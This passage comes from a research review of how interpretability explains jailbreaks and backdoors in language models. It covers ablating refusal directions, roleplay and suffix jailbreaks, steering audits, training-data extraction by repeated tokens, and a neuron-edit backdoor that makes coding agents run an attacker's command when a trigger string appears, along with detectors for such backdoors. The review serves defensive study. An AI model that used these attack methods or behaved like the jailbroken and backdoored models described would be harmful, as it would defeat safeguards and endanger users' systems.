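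Their attempt to describe the signal in words supports the same conclusion. They scored 128 candidate descriptions by how well each matched the probe, and "prompt-injection risk is present" did not rank first on any model. For two of the Qwen models, the best match was that a tool result contains a directive about how to respond. That is close to what the role probes measure, and a harmless directive fits the description just as well. An agent that follows installation guides or works through shared to-do lists for its user regularly reads harmless directives, and such a probe could flag many of them.

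## Intervention experiments on refusal

Research on refusal started with interventions, and since 2024 researchers have switched refusal off and on in open models by editing activations. Studies of prompt injection rely instead on reading activations and making predictions from them, because nobody has yet reliably changed how a model represents the source of a text. Researchers still disagree about which property the refusal edits change, and about whether an attacker who can only send text could cause the same change.

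### One direction in 13 models

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the average activation on 128 harmless instructions from the average on 128 harmful ones. They did this at every layer and at each template token between the user's text and the model's answer, which gave many candidate directions per model. They then used another 32 instructions of each kind to choose one direction that stopped refusals when ablated, caused them when added, and changed the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

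On new requests, ablating the chosen direction nearly eliminated refusal, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues then made the ablation permanent by editing the weights so that no component can write along the direction. The edit needs no examples of harmful answers and costs less than $5 in computing for a model with 70 billion parameters. It also does little other damage. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and school mathematics changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which includes questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

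How well the edit works as a jailbreak depends on the model family. On 159 requests from the HarmBench benchmark, it succeeded 78 to 84 per cent of the time on three Qwen models. On three Llama-2 models, it succeeded only 4 to 23 per cent of the time with the developer's default system prompt, but 61 to 80 per cent without it. An attacker who has the weights can leave the system prompt out, but the low figures are still a problem for the claim about a single direction. The edited Llama-2 70B can no longer write the direction into its residual stream, yet a system prompt cuts the attack success rate from 62.9 to 4.4 per cent, so something other than this direction must be able to hold back harmful answers.

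The study also examined an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens that an optimiser finds and an attacker appends to a request. Arditi and colleagues ran Qwen 1.8B on 128 harmful instructions with no suffix, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The refusal direction stayed strongly active with the random suffix, but the adversarial suffix reduced its activation to about the level of harmless requests. With the adversarial suffix, the eight attention heads that contribute most to the direction also shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. The experiment tested only one suffix on one small model, but it shows that text can suppress the same direction that the researchers had been ablating.

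### A cone of refusal directions

Taking a difference of averages gives one direction per layer and token, so it can't show whether others would work too. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched instead for whole regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. They looked for cones, which have the form

λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂ + … + λ_k v_k, with every λ ≥ 0

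where the vectors v are at right angles to one another. They tested each cone by drawing 256 directions from it and ablating them. In every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found refusal cones with up to five dimensions. A single direction may therefore be enough to control refusal, but it is far from the only one that does.

If ablating any one of the extra directions disables refusal, they are more like necessary steps in a sequence, or they all feed the same later computation. If they were backups, the model would go on refusing after one was ablated. Two directions can be orthogonal in one layer and still interact in later layers. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, concludes from this work that researchers must account for nonlinear effects before calling two directions separate mechanisms.

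It was also unclear what the original direction represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that it might stand for "harm" or "danger". The models refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered nearly all the harmless ones, so comparing the two sets could not separate harmfulness from refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares refused prompts with answered ones, which helps separate the two only if the data include enough harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

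### Recognising harm and refusing it

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, based their study on such mismatched cases. They used three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and read the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last template token before the answer. They had found that removing the template tokens after the request lowered the models' refusal rates on harmful requests from 96–100 per cent to 59–85 per cent.

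At each point, they computed the average activation μ for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it answered. They then scored every other request by which average it was closer to:

score = cos(h, μ_harmful) − cos(h, μ_harmless)

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused, the scores at the end of the request mostly matched whether the request was harmful. At the end of the template, they instead mostly matched whether the model was about to refuse.

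The two points also gave one direction for harmfulness and one for refusal, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama-2. Steering along either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. On Llama-3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals up to 94 per cent of the time and the refusal direction 100 per cent. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect on the other two models.

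To separate the effects of the harmfulness and refusal directions, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction left it at "No". The first result is persuasive because the same steering causes a refusal in ordinary conversation but an affirmative reply here. The second is harder to interpret. If steering along the refusal direction simply makes negative words more likely, it would make "No" more likely however the model judged the request, which could mask a change in that judgement.

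These findings suggest that a jailbroken model may still recognize a request as harmful, but that this recognition no longer leads to refusal. Zhao and colleagues tested this explanation on prompts that had succeeded against each model. They read the harmfulness score at the end of each request and averaged it over layers. The table gives the share of prompts that this score still marked as harmful. The last row covers harmful requests that the model answered without any jailbreak.

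| Successful prompts | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffix | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Persuasive rewording | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |
| Jailbreak template | 100% | 100% | 53.5% |
| No jailbreak | 93.9% | 59.3% | 54.6% |

Adversarial suffixes fit the account well, but persuasion often does not, because it can lower the harmfulness score itself. The plain harmful requests in the last row are also a problem for the account. In both Llama-3 and Qwen2, over 40 per cent of those the model answered did not count as harmful on this measure, so the failure there seems to be in recognising harm. Zhao and colleagues point out that the cut-off of zero may not be the best one, but the account clearly doesn't cover every successful request.

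The score is still useful. Llama Guard 3, a separate model Meta trained to detect unsafe text, caught between 0 and 17.8 per cent of the same persuasion attacks. Zhao and colleagues did not test the score against an attacker trying to lower it.

### Roleplay leaves the request in plain view

A roleplay jailbreak surrounds a harmful request with a persona and a scenario but leaves the request readable. If a model can recognise a request as harmful without refusing it, this is a likely place to see it. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, paired 920 harmful requests from two benchmarks with benign counterparts on the same topic and in the same form. They put both versions into four roleplay frames, each made up of a persona, a scenario and closing instructions. Across four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, average refusal rates ranged from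 41.0 to 99.4 per cent for the bare harmful requests and from 0 to 10.4 per cent for the framed ones.

To see what happened inside the models, they subtracted the average activation for benign requests from the average for harmful ones. They did this without the frame, which gives a vector r, and with it, which gives a vector δ. The share of the original contrast that survives is

ρ = (δ·r) / (r·r)

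If r = (4, 0) and δ = (1, 2), then ρ = 4/16 = 0.25. The framed contrast δ is more than half as long as the original r, but most of it is perpendicular to r, and ρ does not measure that part.

In the three models that allowed the comparison, ρ was 0.75 to 0.80 on the request tokens when the frame had removed a refusal, but only 0.09 to 0.14 on the first tokens of the answer, as the account predicts. However, ρ at the start of the answer was also low, at 0.26 to 0.30, when the model refused despite the frame. Most of the contrast disappears there in both cases, and a refusal differs from a successful jailbreak by the smaller gap between about 0.3 and 0.1.

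Chowdhury and colleagues report a flaw in their comparison. In the Llama and Qwen models, the bare requests came with a short system message and the framed ones did not, so the two conditions differ in more than the roleplay. Gemma received no system message in either condition and still showed the pattern, with values of 0.80 at the request and 0.11 at the start of the answer. The missing message is therefore unlikely to explain everything, but its effect on Llama and Qwen remains unknown.

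Chowdhury and colleagues then edited the activations at the start of the answer. Adding back the missing contrast, r − δ, restored refusal in up to 100 per cent of jailbroken cases. They call this result exploratory because they built and tested the edit on the same requests. On held-out requests, they shifted the activations towards the average for prompts that lacked one part of the frame. When the frame had no persona, this reduced harmful compliance and raised refusal in all four models on average. It also made the models refuse more benign requests. Removing the effect of the scenario in this way raised benign refusals by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. Because this edit made Gemma refuse almost everything, it increased refusal without restoring the link between harm and refusal.

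The effect of each part of the frame also depends on the other parts. Without a persona, adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 points, and adding the closing instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7. A part that has little effect alone can have a large effect in combination, so a filter that looks for one suspicious element could miss the attack.

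In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers traced much of the scenario's effect to three attention heads. When they replaced the heads' outputs with those from the same request without the scenario, harmful compliance fell by 56.2 points. The reverse swap raised it by only 20.5 points. They suspected that the heads distinguish acting out a scenario from analysing it, but swaps between different wordings of the analysis instruction also changed compliance, so they could control the behaviour but could not say what the heads compute.

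### Seven jailbreaks on five models

*JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that jailbreaks work by making harmful prompts look safe inside the model. The study applied seven jailbreak methods to three Llama models and two Vicuna models, which are Llama models with further training.

To train probes, He and colleagues paired 200 harmful prompts with safe rewrites and used 70 per cent of the pairs. On the remaining pairs, the probes for Llama-2 7B reached about 99 per cent accuracy. These probes classified prompts from three of the jailbreak methods as safe at every layer. They classified prompts from two others, AutoDAN and PAIR, as safe at first but as harmful by the last layers. The researchers also note that some successful attacks stayed close to the harmful group.

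The conflict with Zhao and colleagues is probably smaller than it seems, because these probes read only the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations reflect whether the model will refuse or comply. When He and colleagues translated two of their three kinds of probe direction into words, the "safe" end gave words such as "Sure" and the "harmful" end gave words such as "Sorry" and "cannot". A probe for refusal would give the same words. The probes may have classified the jailbreak prompts as safe simply because the model was about to comply.

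He and colleagues also looked for components that push the answer towards refusing or agreeing. In Llama-2 7B, they found one attention head that contributes most to words of refusal and another that contributes most to words of agreement. The table shows how active each head was, scaled so that the refusal head is at 1 on plain harmful requests and the agreement head is at 1 on plain safe ones.

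| Input to Llama-2 7B | Refusal head | Agreement head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Adversarial suffix | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| PAIR | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| AutoDAN | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| GPTFuzz | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| DeepInception | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Plain safe request | −0.08 | 1.00 |

The paper's figures don't support its conclusion that all the jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal and strengthen the agreement signal. The adversarial suffix and PAIR left the refusal head as active as before and strengthened only the agreement signal, while GPTFuzz mainly weakened refusal. Arditi and colleagues, by contrast, found that their suffix suppressed the refusal direction. The two suffix results may both be correct, because one head is not the whole direction and the studies used different models and suffixes. The results suggest that a monitor for a missing refusal signal would not catch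 every attack.

The main quantitative result is a correlation between how safe the probe rates a jailbreak prompt and how far the prompt shifts the two kinds of head. The correlation ranges from 0.64 to 0.79 across the five models. Part of it follows from the method, because He and colleagues used the probe's direction to choose the words of refusal and agreement, and then used those words to choose the heads.

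Their tracking of whole answers showed that a model sometimes began with an apology and a refusal but then gave the harmful content, a pattern the other studies miss. In an AutoDAN example, the refusal head was strongly active for the first few words, but its activity then faded. Measurements taken only before the answer starts would record such a case as a working refusal.

### Three ways of changing the weights

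Attacks that change the weights also test whether a model still recognizes harmful requests after it stops refusing them. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) compared three such attacks on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B: fine-tuning on harmful answers, reinforcement learning that rewards harmful answers, and removal of the refusal direction from the weights. All three brought the models' scores close to the top of a five-point harmfulness scale.

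Kabir and Tiganj then had the altered models judge harmful requests instead of answering them. After reinforcement learning, the models still judged that the requests broke the rules and that an assistant should refuse them, about as firmly as the original models did. Fine-tuning greatly weakened these judgements. Removing the refusal direction barely changed them in Llama and weakened them somewhat in Qwen.

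Reinforcement learning thus gives a clear example of a model that recognises harm and complies anyway. That recognition can still affect the answer. After reinforcement learning, Qwen and Llama both had the maximum harmfulness score of 5. When Kabir and Tiganj added an instruction to reflect on safety first, Qwen's score fell to 1, the minimum, and Llama's to 2.7. They describe the fine-tuned models as barely sensitive to this instruction. That is true of Qwen, whose score fell from 4.8 to 4.1, but Llama's fell from 4.9 to 2.5, slightly more than after reinforcement learning.

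The collapse under fine-tuning contradicts the finding of Zhao and colleagues, who fine-tuned their models on up to 400 harmful examples and found the internal harmfulness score almost unchanged. But Zhao and colleagues read activations, while Kabir and Tiganj relied on the models' answers to a structured set of questions. Kabir and Tiganj's fine-tuning also badly damaged the models' general abilities. Scores for following instructions fell from 68.9 to 24.9 per cent in Qwen and from 60.3 to 23.6 in Llama, and Llama's score in school mathematics fell from 76.9 to 2.4. The answers of a model this damaged may not reflect a judgement that its activations still contain. Nobody has yet applied both measurements to the same fine-tuned model.

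Finally, Kabir and Tiganj tried to repair the altered models by putting back the refusal direction from the original model. This strongly restored refusal where they had removed the direction, partly restored it after reinforcement learning, and had almost no effect after fine-tuning. Models that are equally willing to help with harmful requests can therefore need different repairs.

### Steering eight open models

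In *Breaking Bad*, Agarwal, Kaur and colleagues (2025) used steering to audit eight open models from four families. They compared two methods of finding a direction for jailbroken behaviour. Representation Engineering computes the difference in activations within each pair of contrasting prompts and takes the main axis along which these differences vary. Universal Steering uses the concept vectors of Beaglehole and colleagues (*Science*, 2026).

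A concept vector comes from a predictor f that researchers train to tell from an activation whether a prompt has the concept. They then measure in which directions the prediction changes fastest, by averaging over the training activations:

M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(hᵢ) ∇f(hᵢ)ᵀ

The gradient ∇f(h) points in the direction in which f changes fastest at h. The researchers retrain the predictor with more weight on the directions that stand out in M, repeat the cycle several times, and use the dominant direction as the concept vector. This procedure favours what helps to predict the label, whereas a difference of averages includes anything that happens to differ between the two groups of prompts. Agarwal and colleagues steered every layer with these vectors, but steered only the most influential layers when they used Representation Engineering.

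For each model and method, they searched for a suitable steering strength on 10 harmful requests and then tested it on 100 others. Another language model, Grok-4, sorted the answers into refusals, gibberish, changes of subject and compliance. The table gives the share of answers that Grok-4 labelled as compliance.

| Model | Universal Steering | Representation Engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 57% |
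| Llama-3.3-70B (compressed) | 91% | 83% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 94% | 76% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2% | 59% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57% | 82% |
| Phi4-3.8B | 1% | 67% |
| Phi4-14B | 55% | 0% |

The larger Llama and Qwen models were more vulnerable than the smaller ones under both methods. The larger model was clearly safer only in the GPT-oss family.

The disagreements between the methods matter more for an audit, because a low figure can simply mean that the method found a poor direction or strength. Universal Steering alone would have made Phi4-3.8B look nearly immune, and Representation Engineering alone would have done the same for Phi4-14B. The zeros for GPT-oss-120B are stronger evidence of resistance because both methods failed. The model refused at low strengths and produced gibberish at high strengths, and the search found nothing useful in between. A better direction may still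 exist that neither method found.

### Do the judges count real compliance?

An attack success rate depends on what the judge counts as compliance. Agarwal and colleagues used a single judge, Grok-4, which had also helped write the test requests. They tried GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but both declined to grade. A separate category for gibberish deals with the crudest errors, but it doesn't catch fluent answers that are useless. The paper's example of compliance, an answer from Qwen3-0.6B about counterfeiting money, tells the user to use a fake bill.

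Kabir and Tiganj measured how often models with altered weights complied with harmful requests and how often the compliant answers contained valid harmful content. Across the altered models, between 67 and 82 per cent of the compliant answers were valid. The fine-tuned Llama model complied with 46.0 per cent of the requests and gave a valid harmful answer to 30.9 per cent, although it had scored 4.9 out of 5 for harmfulness on another benchmark. Reinforcement learning made empty compliance especially common. When asked about things that don't exist, the models trained this way made up an answer at least 97 per cent of the time, compared with 60.8 per cent for the original Qwen and 16.0 per cent for the original Llama.

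Stricter judging lowers the figures, but the effect remains. By the same measure, the unaltered models gave valid harmful answers to about 20 per cent of the requests, and every altered model did so more often, up to 66.4 per cent. Nobody has applied this stricter judging to the steering audit, so its 91 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B is best read as the share of answers that one judge rated compliant.

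### From edited activations to text

Steering shows that a model would comply if its activations were in a certain state, but not that any text can produce that state. The main objection to steering as evidence is that a large push can move activations into states that no input would produce. In the audit, every model that Agarwal and colleagues steered strongly enough produced gibberish, which is a visible sign of this problem. A coherent answer at a lower strength is better evidence, but it may still depend on a combination of activations that never occurs in normal use.

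The objection also applies to ablation, though less strongly because ablation adds no large vector. No ordinary prompt would make the projection onto the refusal direction exactly zero at every token and layer. Swapping activations between prompts, as Chowdhury and colleagues did with the three attention heads, uses only values that the model computes on real prompts. But the edited run combines activations from two runs, and there may be no single prompt that would produce that combination.

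Measurements on working text attacks come closer to an answer. The suffix that Arditi and colleagues studied lowered activation along the refusal direction through text alone, and the roleplay frames weakened the contrast at the start of the answer. In both cases, though, the researchers examined the model's internals after they already had a successful attack. The results support the proposed mechanism, but they don't show that researchers can use it to predict which new prompts will work.

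Resistance to steering does not predict resistance to text attacks either. GPT-oss-120B withstood both steering methods, but the plain-text forged reasoning of Ye and colleagues succeeded against it more than 80 per cent of the time. That attack exploits how the model assigns roles to text, a weakness that steering along a jailbreak direction may not affect. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* found a correlation between some tampering attacks and text attacks, so a successful steering attack gives an evaluator reason to search harder for a text attack, but a failed one is not a sign that the model is safe.

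In 2024, Arditi and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether jailbreak prompts optimised on open models transfer to closed ones. Researchers have since used weaknesses found inside open models to create text attacks that partly transfer to closed models. Peng and colleagues, for example, did this by using internal concepts to choose which framings to try.

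## Case studies of single circuits, neurons and planted backdoors

Studies of refusal start from a behaviour that researchers already care about, while a case study can start from something smaller, such as an odd output or an unexpected cluster of numbers, and trace one computation to find the cause. The weaknesses found this way are often narrow, but researchers can sometimes explain them much more precisely than they could from a probe score, and a few of these explanations have led to fixes.

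### Glitch tokens

In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were clustering the token embeddings of two open models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, as part of their work on automatic prompt generation. Near the centre of the whole set of embeddings, they unexpectedly found odd strings, including "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username. OpenAI's GPT-3 models used the same vocabulary, so Rumbelow and Watkins asked them to repeat the strings. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023) reports that the models often failed, instead giving a different word, replying that they couldn't hear the question, or insulting the user.

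The likely cause is a mismatch between the training data and the text used to build the model's vocabulary, which developers fix before training. Some Reddit users had posted so often in a forum devoted to counting upwards that their names became single tokens. If the training data then left out most of those posts, the tokens would rarely have appeared in training. Their embeddings would have stayed close to their starting values, and the later layers would never have learned to process them.

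Outsiders couldn't check this explanation against OpenAI's training data. But if it is right, such tokens should be detectable in other models from the weights alone. Sander Land and Max Bartolo tested this in *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024). They ranked tokens by measures computed from the weights, prompted the models to test the likely candidates, and found under-trained tokens in a wide range of models.

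Once developers know the cause, they can easily fix the problem by removing the unused tokens from the vocabulary or blocking them in the input. ChatGPT stopped reacting to the best-known glitch tokens within weeks, and OpenAI's later vocabularies no longer contain most of them. The vulnerability is minor. An attacker can use a glitch token to make a model misread a text, but that alone doesn't give the text any authority or make the model give a forbidden answer.

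### A circuit for acronyms

Jorge García-Carrasco, Alejandro Maté and Juan Trujillo worked in the opposite direction, from a known computation to its weak points. In *How Does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024), they studied how GPT-2 Small predicts the third letter of an acronym when given a phrase such as "Chief Executive Officer" and the first two letters. They traced this ability to 8 of the model's 144 attention heads. The most important of these heads use position to find the right word and copy its initial into the answer.

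*Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) looks for weaknesses in the same circuit. It generates phrases on which the model predicts the wrong letter, then examines how the circuit processes them. The errors cluster on certain letters, and the paper traces them to attention heads that normally copy the letter.

Knowing the circuit helped less in finding the errors than the paper's title suggests, because searching for phrases that cause errors requires no knowledge of the circuit. It did help explain the errors, which was feasible because there were only eight heads to inspect. The method does not include a way to fix them. GPT-2 Small is also a tiny model from 2019, and nobody has isolated a circuit for refusal in a current model nearly as precisely.

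### Why repeating a word derails a model

When a user asks a model to repeat one word indefinitely, the model often drifts into unrelated text. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) that this can be a security problem, because some of the text ChatGPT produced was training data. About $200 worth of queries yielded more than 10,000 passages memorised word for word. It was unclear why the attack worked.

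*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) explains the phenomenon in open models through the attention sink, a learned pattern in which attention heads place unneeded weight on the first token. A head's weights always add up to 1, so it must distribute them even when no token holds useful information for it. To direct this weight to the first token, the model has to mark that token. The first layer can distinguish it because it has no earlier tokens to attend to. A few MLP neurons then add a very large vector to its residual stream, which attracts the attention of later heads.

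A long run of identical tokens defeats this way of recognising the first one. The output of an attention head at position t is

o_t = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + α_t v_t, with α₁ + α₂ + … + α_t = 1

where v is what each token carries and α is its weight. The first token attends only to itself, so its output is v₁. If all the tokens are identical, every v is the same, and the output at any later position is also v₁, whatever the weights are.

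Other text before the repeated word only delays the effect. If that text attracts as much attention in total as ten repeats do, it gets half the weight after 10 repeats but only 10/1,010, or about 1 per cent, after 1,000. The neurons then respond to the repeated tokens as if each were the first, and later heads attend to the wrong positions.

To test the explanation, Yona and colleagues constructed sequences without repetition that should disrupt the same circuit, and these also made the models fail. They then wrote a patch for the responsible neurons, and report that it stops the failure without harming the model's general performance. But the patch leaves any memorised text in the weights, where another attack may extract it. Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that the same circuit caused the ChatGPT leak, because that model's weights are closed.

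### A refusal that comes one sentence late

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The attacker wrote a nonsense phrase whose initials spelled "bomb", then asked the model to put the initials together and explain how to make what they spelled. The model wrote the word, began a sentence of instructions, and refused only in the next sentence. It refused immediately when asked plainly how to make a bomb.

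The researchers traced the answer with an attribution graph. To build one, they replace the model's MLPs with a more readable network that approximates them, then follow which features contributed to which others on a single prompt. Because the approximation is imperfect, they check the important steps by intervening in the original model.

The graph showed two successive failures. No feature for bombs was active before the answer began. Several groups of features each picked out a few initials and promoted part of the word, and their contributions combined only in the output. The model therefore couldn't detect the harmful word until it had written it and read it back as input. Even then it continued, because features linked to grammar and to following the instruction pushed it to finish the sentence. The model refused sooner when the researchers suppressed features of this kind, and continued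 for longer when they prevented it from using the punctuation that would have ended the sentence.

Zhao and colleagues described models that recognise harm but don't refuse it. In this attack, the model doesn't recognise the harm at first, and it is still slow to refuse once it does. A detector that reads only the user's request would probably miss the attack, but one that also reads the answer as the model writes it might catch it. The study did not repair the model, and it followed only a handful of prompts in depth. The researchers say their graphs satisfactorily explained only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

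### Insecure code

A coding assistant can create a security hole without an attacker's involvement. Typically, the model writes code that inserts a user's input directly into a database query, which lets a hostile user change the query. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which about 40 per cent of the code that GitHub's Copilot wrote contained vulnerabilities.

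*Surgical Repair of Insecure Code Generation in LLMs*, a 2026 preprint by Gustavo Sandoval and colleagues, reports that models that wrote a security flaw could also identify and explain it when asked directly. The researchers call this the Format-Reliability Gap, and they reject the explanation that the models never learned what insecure code looks like. They conclude that the network represents the risky pattern from its earliest layers, but that this representation has no effect on the output until the final layer, where the pressure to produce well-formed code outweighs it.

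Based on this diagnosis, they repair the model by adding a steering vector for each type of vulnerability to strengthen the security signal where it is outweighed. This reduced insecure code by up to 74 per cent, and the preprint reports that both the mechanism and the repair hold for five models and six types of vulnerability. *The Format-Reliability Gap* (Sandoval, 2026) still leaves open how stable the single-layer account is across architectures and sizes, whether several vectors would interfere when one program has several risks, and how well steering would withstand inputs designed to evade it.

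Wendlinger and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They used pairs of code snippets that differ only in whether they are secure. Each prompt contains both versions as options A and B, in random order, and the researchers recorded the activations once with each letter as the answer. The average difference gives a direction for security. They computed one such direction for each programming language, and another for functional correctness (whether the code works). The table shows the cosine similarities between these directions.

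| Model | Security, Python and C++ | Security, Python and Java | Security and correctness, Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| Code Llama | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| StarCoder2 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.44 |

The similarities between languages suggest a general representation of security. The last column is a check on whether a direction read from the answer letter might stand for "the better option" rather than for security, in which case the security and correctness directions should be nearly the same. They are almost at right angles in the two Llama models but overlap considerably in DeepSeek-Coder.

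Wendlinger and colleagues then compared the security direction with the activation at each token of finished functions. In their example, the activations for a function that hashes passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm, pointed against the direction, while those for a secure version pointed along it. They conclude that models often internally represent flaws while writing them. In a separate analysis, the activations clustered by type of flaw, such as memory errors or missing input checks.

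The word "aware" may overstate this result. *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (2026) studied eight code models and found that the signal for a vulnerability is easier to read as a difference between two paired snippets than as a label that separates all safe code from all unsafe code. The A/B prompts supply such a pair. A model writing a program has no corrected version to compare it with, so a direction that separates paired snippets well could still be poor at detecting a vulnerability in a single piece of code.

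Researchers also disagree about how well models spot flaws when asked. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) found that probes distinguish secure from vulnerable code far better than ordinary prompts do, which seems to conflict with Sandoval's claim that models can explain the flaws they write. Both could be right if models can name well-known types of flaw but miss others. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025), which looked only at outputs, found that the gap between recognising a flaw and acting on it was clearest for flaws that involve several steps or a configuration.

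Where the failure occurs is even less certain. Wendlinger and colleagues steered one layer at a time and measured how often the model switched between the secure and the insecure option. Steering had a strong effect in the middle layers and almost none in the last ones, where Sandoval and colleagues place the failure. The results may conflict because choosing between two snippets is a different task from writing one. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DeepGuard*, argue that the cues can be spread over many layers and fade near the output. They train models using several layers at once, and report on average 11.9 per cent more code that is both secure and correct than strong existing methods produce. This agrees with Sandoval and colleagues about what goes wrong near the output, but not with the idea that the whole failure occurs in one place.

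In *Position*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues ask whether reported gains in secure coding reflect reasoning about security or only a change in surface patterns that hides the flaws. Better benchmark scores don't settle this question. Steering could change only the surface patterns, for instance by making a familiar safe function name more likely whether or not the program uses the function correctly.

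The same vectors can also make generated code less secure. Wendlinger and colleagues found it easier to steer a model towards the insecure option than towards the secure one, and *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* reports that its method can be used to make vulnerable code more likely. Someone could distribute a model altered in this way to weaken the software that other people write with it.

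### A backdoor in a few dormant neurons

In November 2026, Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft described a much smaller and more precise alteration in *Lazare, veni foras*. Their method, Lazarus, plants a backdoor by editing fewer than ten neurons. It finds dormant neurons, whose removal barely changes a model's predictions, and rewrites them so that they stay almost inactive on ordinary text but push the output towards the attacker's command when a trigger appears. Claude Code, a coding agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.5, had discovered the central idea on its own in February.

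The targets were models that act as agents with access to a command line. The trigger can be an ordinary string, such as the name of a repository in the user's request, the name of a server in a tool's output, or a date. The backdoor only needs to produce a short command, which can fetch a longer program and run it with all the agent's permissions.

On Nemotron-Terminal-8B, editing seven neurons made the model issue the command in at least 98.8 per cent of the test runs that contained the trigger, and in none of the harmless runs. The edit worked less well on Qwen3.6-27B, succeeding 51.0 per cent of the time when the researchers fitted it to 23 example runs and 83.7 per cent when they used about 2,400. Zeng and colleagues call this model "equally vulnerable", which overstates their figures. In an agent format not used in the fitting, an edited model issued the exact command only 40 per cent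 of the time.

Ordinary testing won't reveal such an edit, since the edited Qwen model scored close to the original on mathematics and command-line tasks. The attacker needs a way to change the stored weights, such as using a compromised account or uploading a doctored copy of a popular model. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

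Lazarus exploits neurons that a model can work without. By contrast, *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin et al., 2026) found that disabling a very small set of critical neurons makes a model's performance collapse. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore has good reason to avoid disrupting these neurons.

### Finding a backdoor without knowing the trigger

The edited neurons stand out because an edit changes a few weights greatly, while ordinary further training changes many weights slightly. Zeng and colleagues had an AI agent build a detector that inspects a model without access to the original model. The detector flagged 91.4 per cent of the edited models and 9.7 per cent of the clean ones.

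That false-positive rate is high for a site that hosts many models. If 10 out of 10,000 uploads contained such an edit, the detector would flag about 9 of them along with about 969 clean models, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its warnings would be correct. Comparing a model with its original weights is far more reliable, as Help Net Security reports, but requires a trustworthy original. Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam pointed out in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that catching experimental edits does not show that a scanner would catch an attacker who designs around it.

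The activation probe of MacDiarmid and colleagues detects that a backdoor has just been triggered. It can raise an alarm while a model is in use, but a buyer can't use it to check whether an untriggered model contains a backdoor. It also may not work on Lazarus. At least until the command starts to appear in the text, the activations before the edited neurons are the same as in the clean model, so a probe that reads them can't detect the backdoor.

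Another Microsoft team, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), built a scanner to find the trigger itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* relies on the fact that models with trained-in backdoors tend to memorise the poisoned training examples. The scanner gets the model to reproduce memorised text, then tests fragments of that text as possible triggers. A real trigger makes some attention heads focus on it in isolation from the rest of the prompt and makes the output much less random. The scanner needs the model's files and works best when the planted behaviour is a fixed output, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026). A Lazarus edit involves no poisoned training, so the scanner would probably find no memorised examples to extract.

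In *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred models with backdoors, some of which switch off refusal. They used these models to test whether a defender who knows what a backdoor is for can detect it by looking at the matching direction inside the model. They measured the size of the refusal direction in six base models and their backdoored versions, and the differences were too small to serve as a detector.

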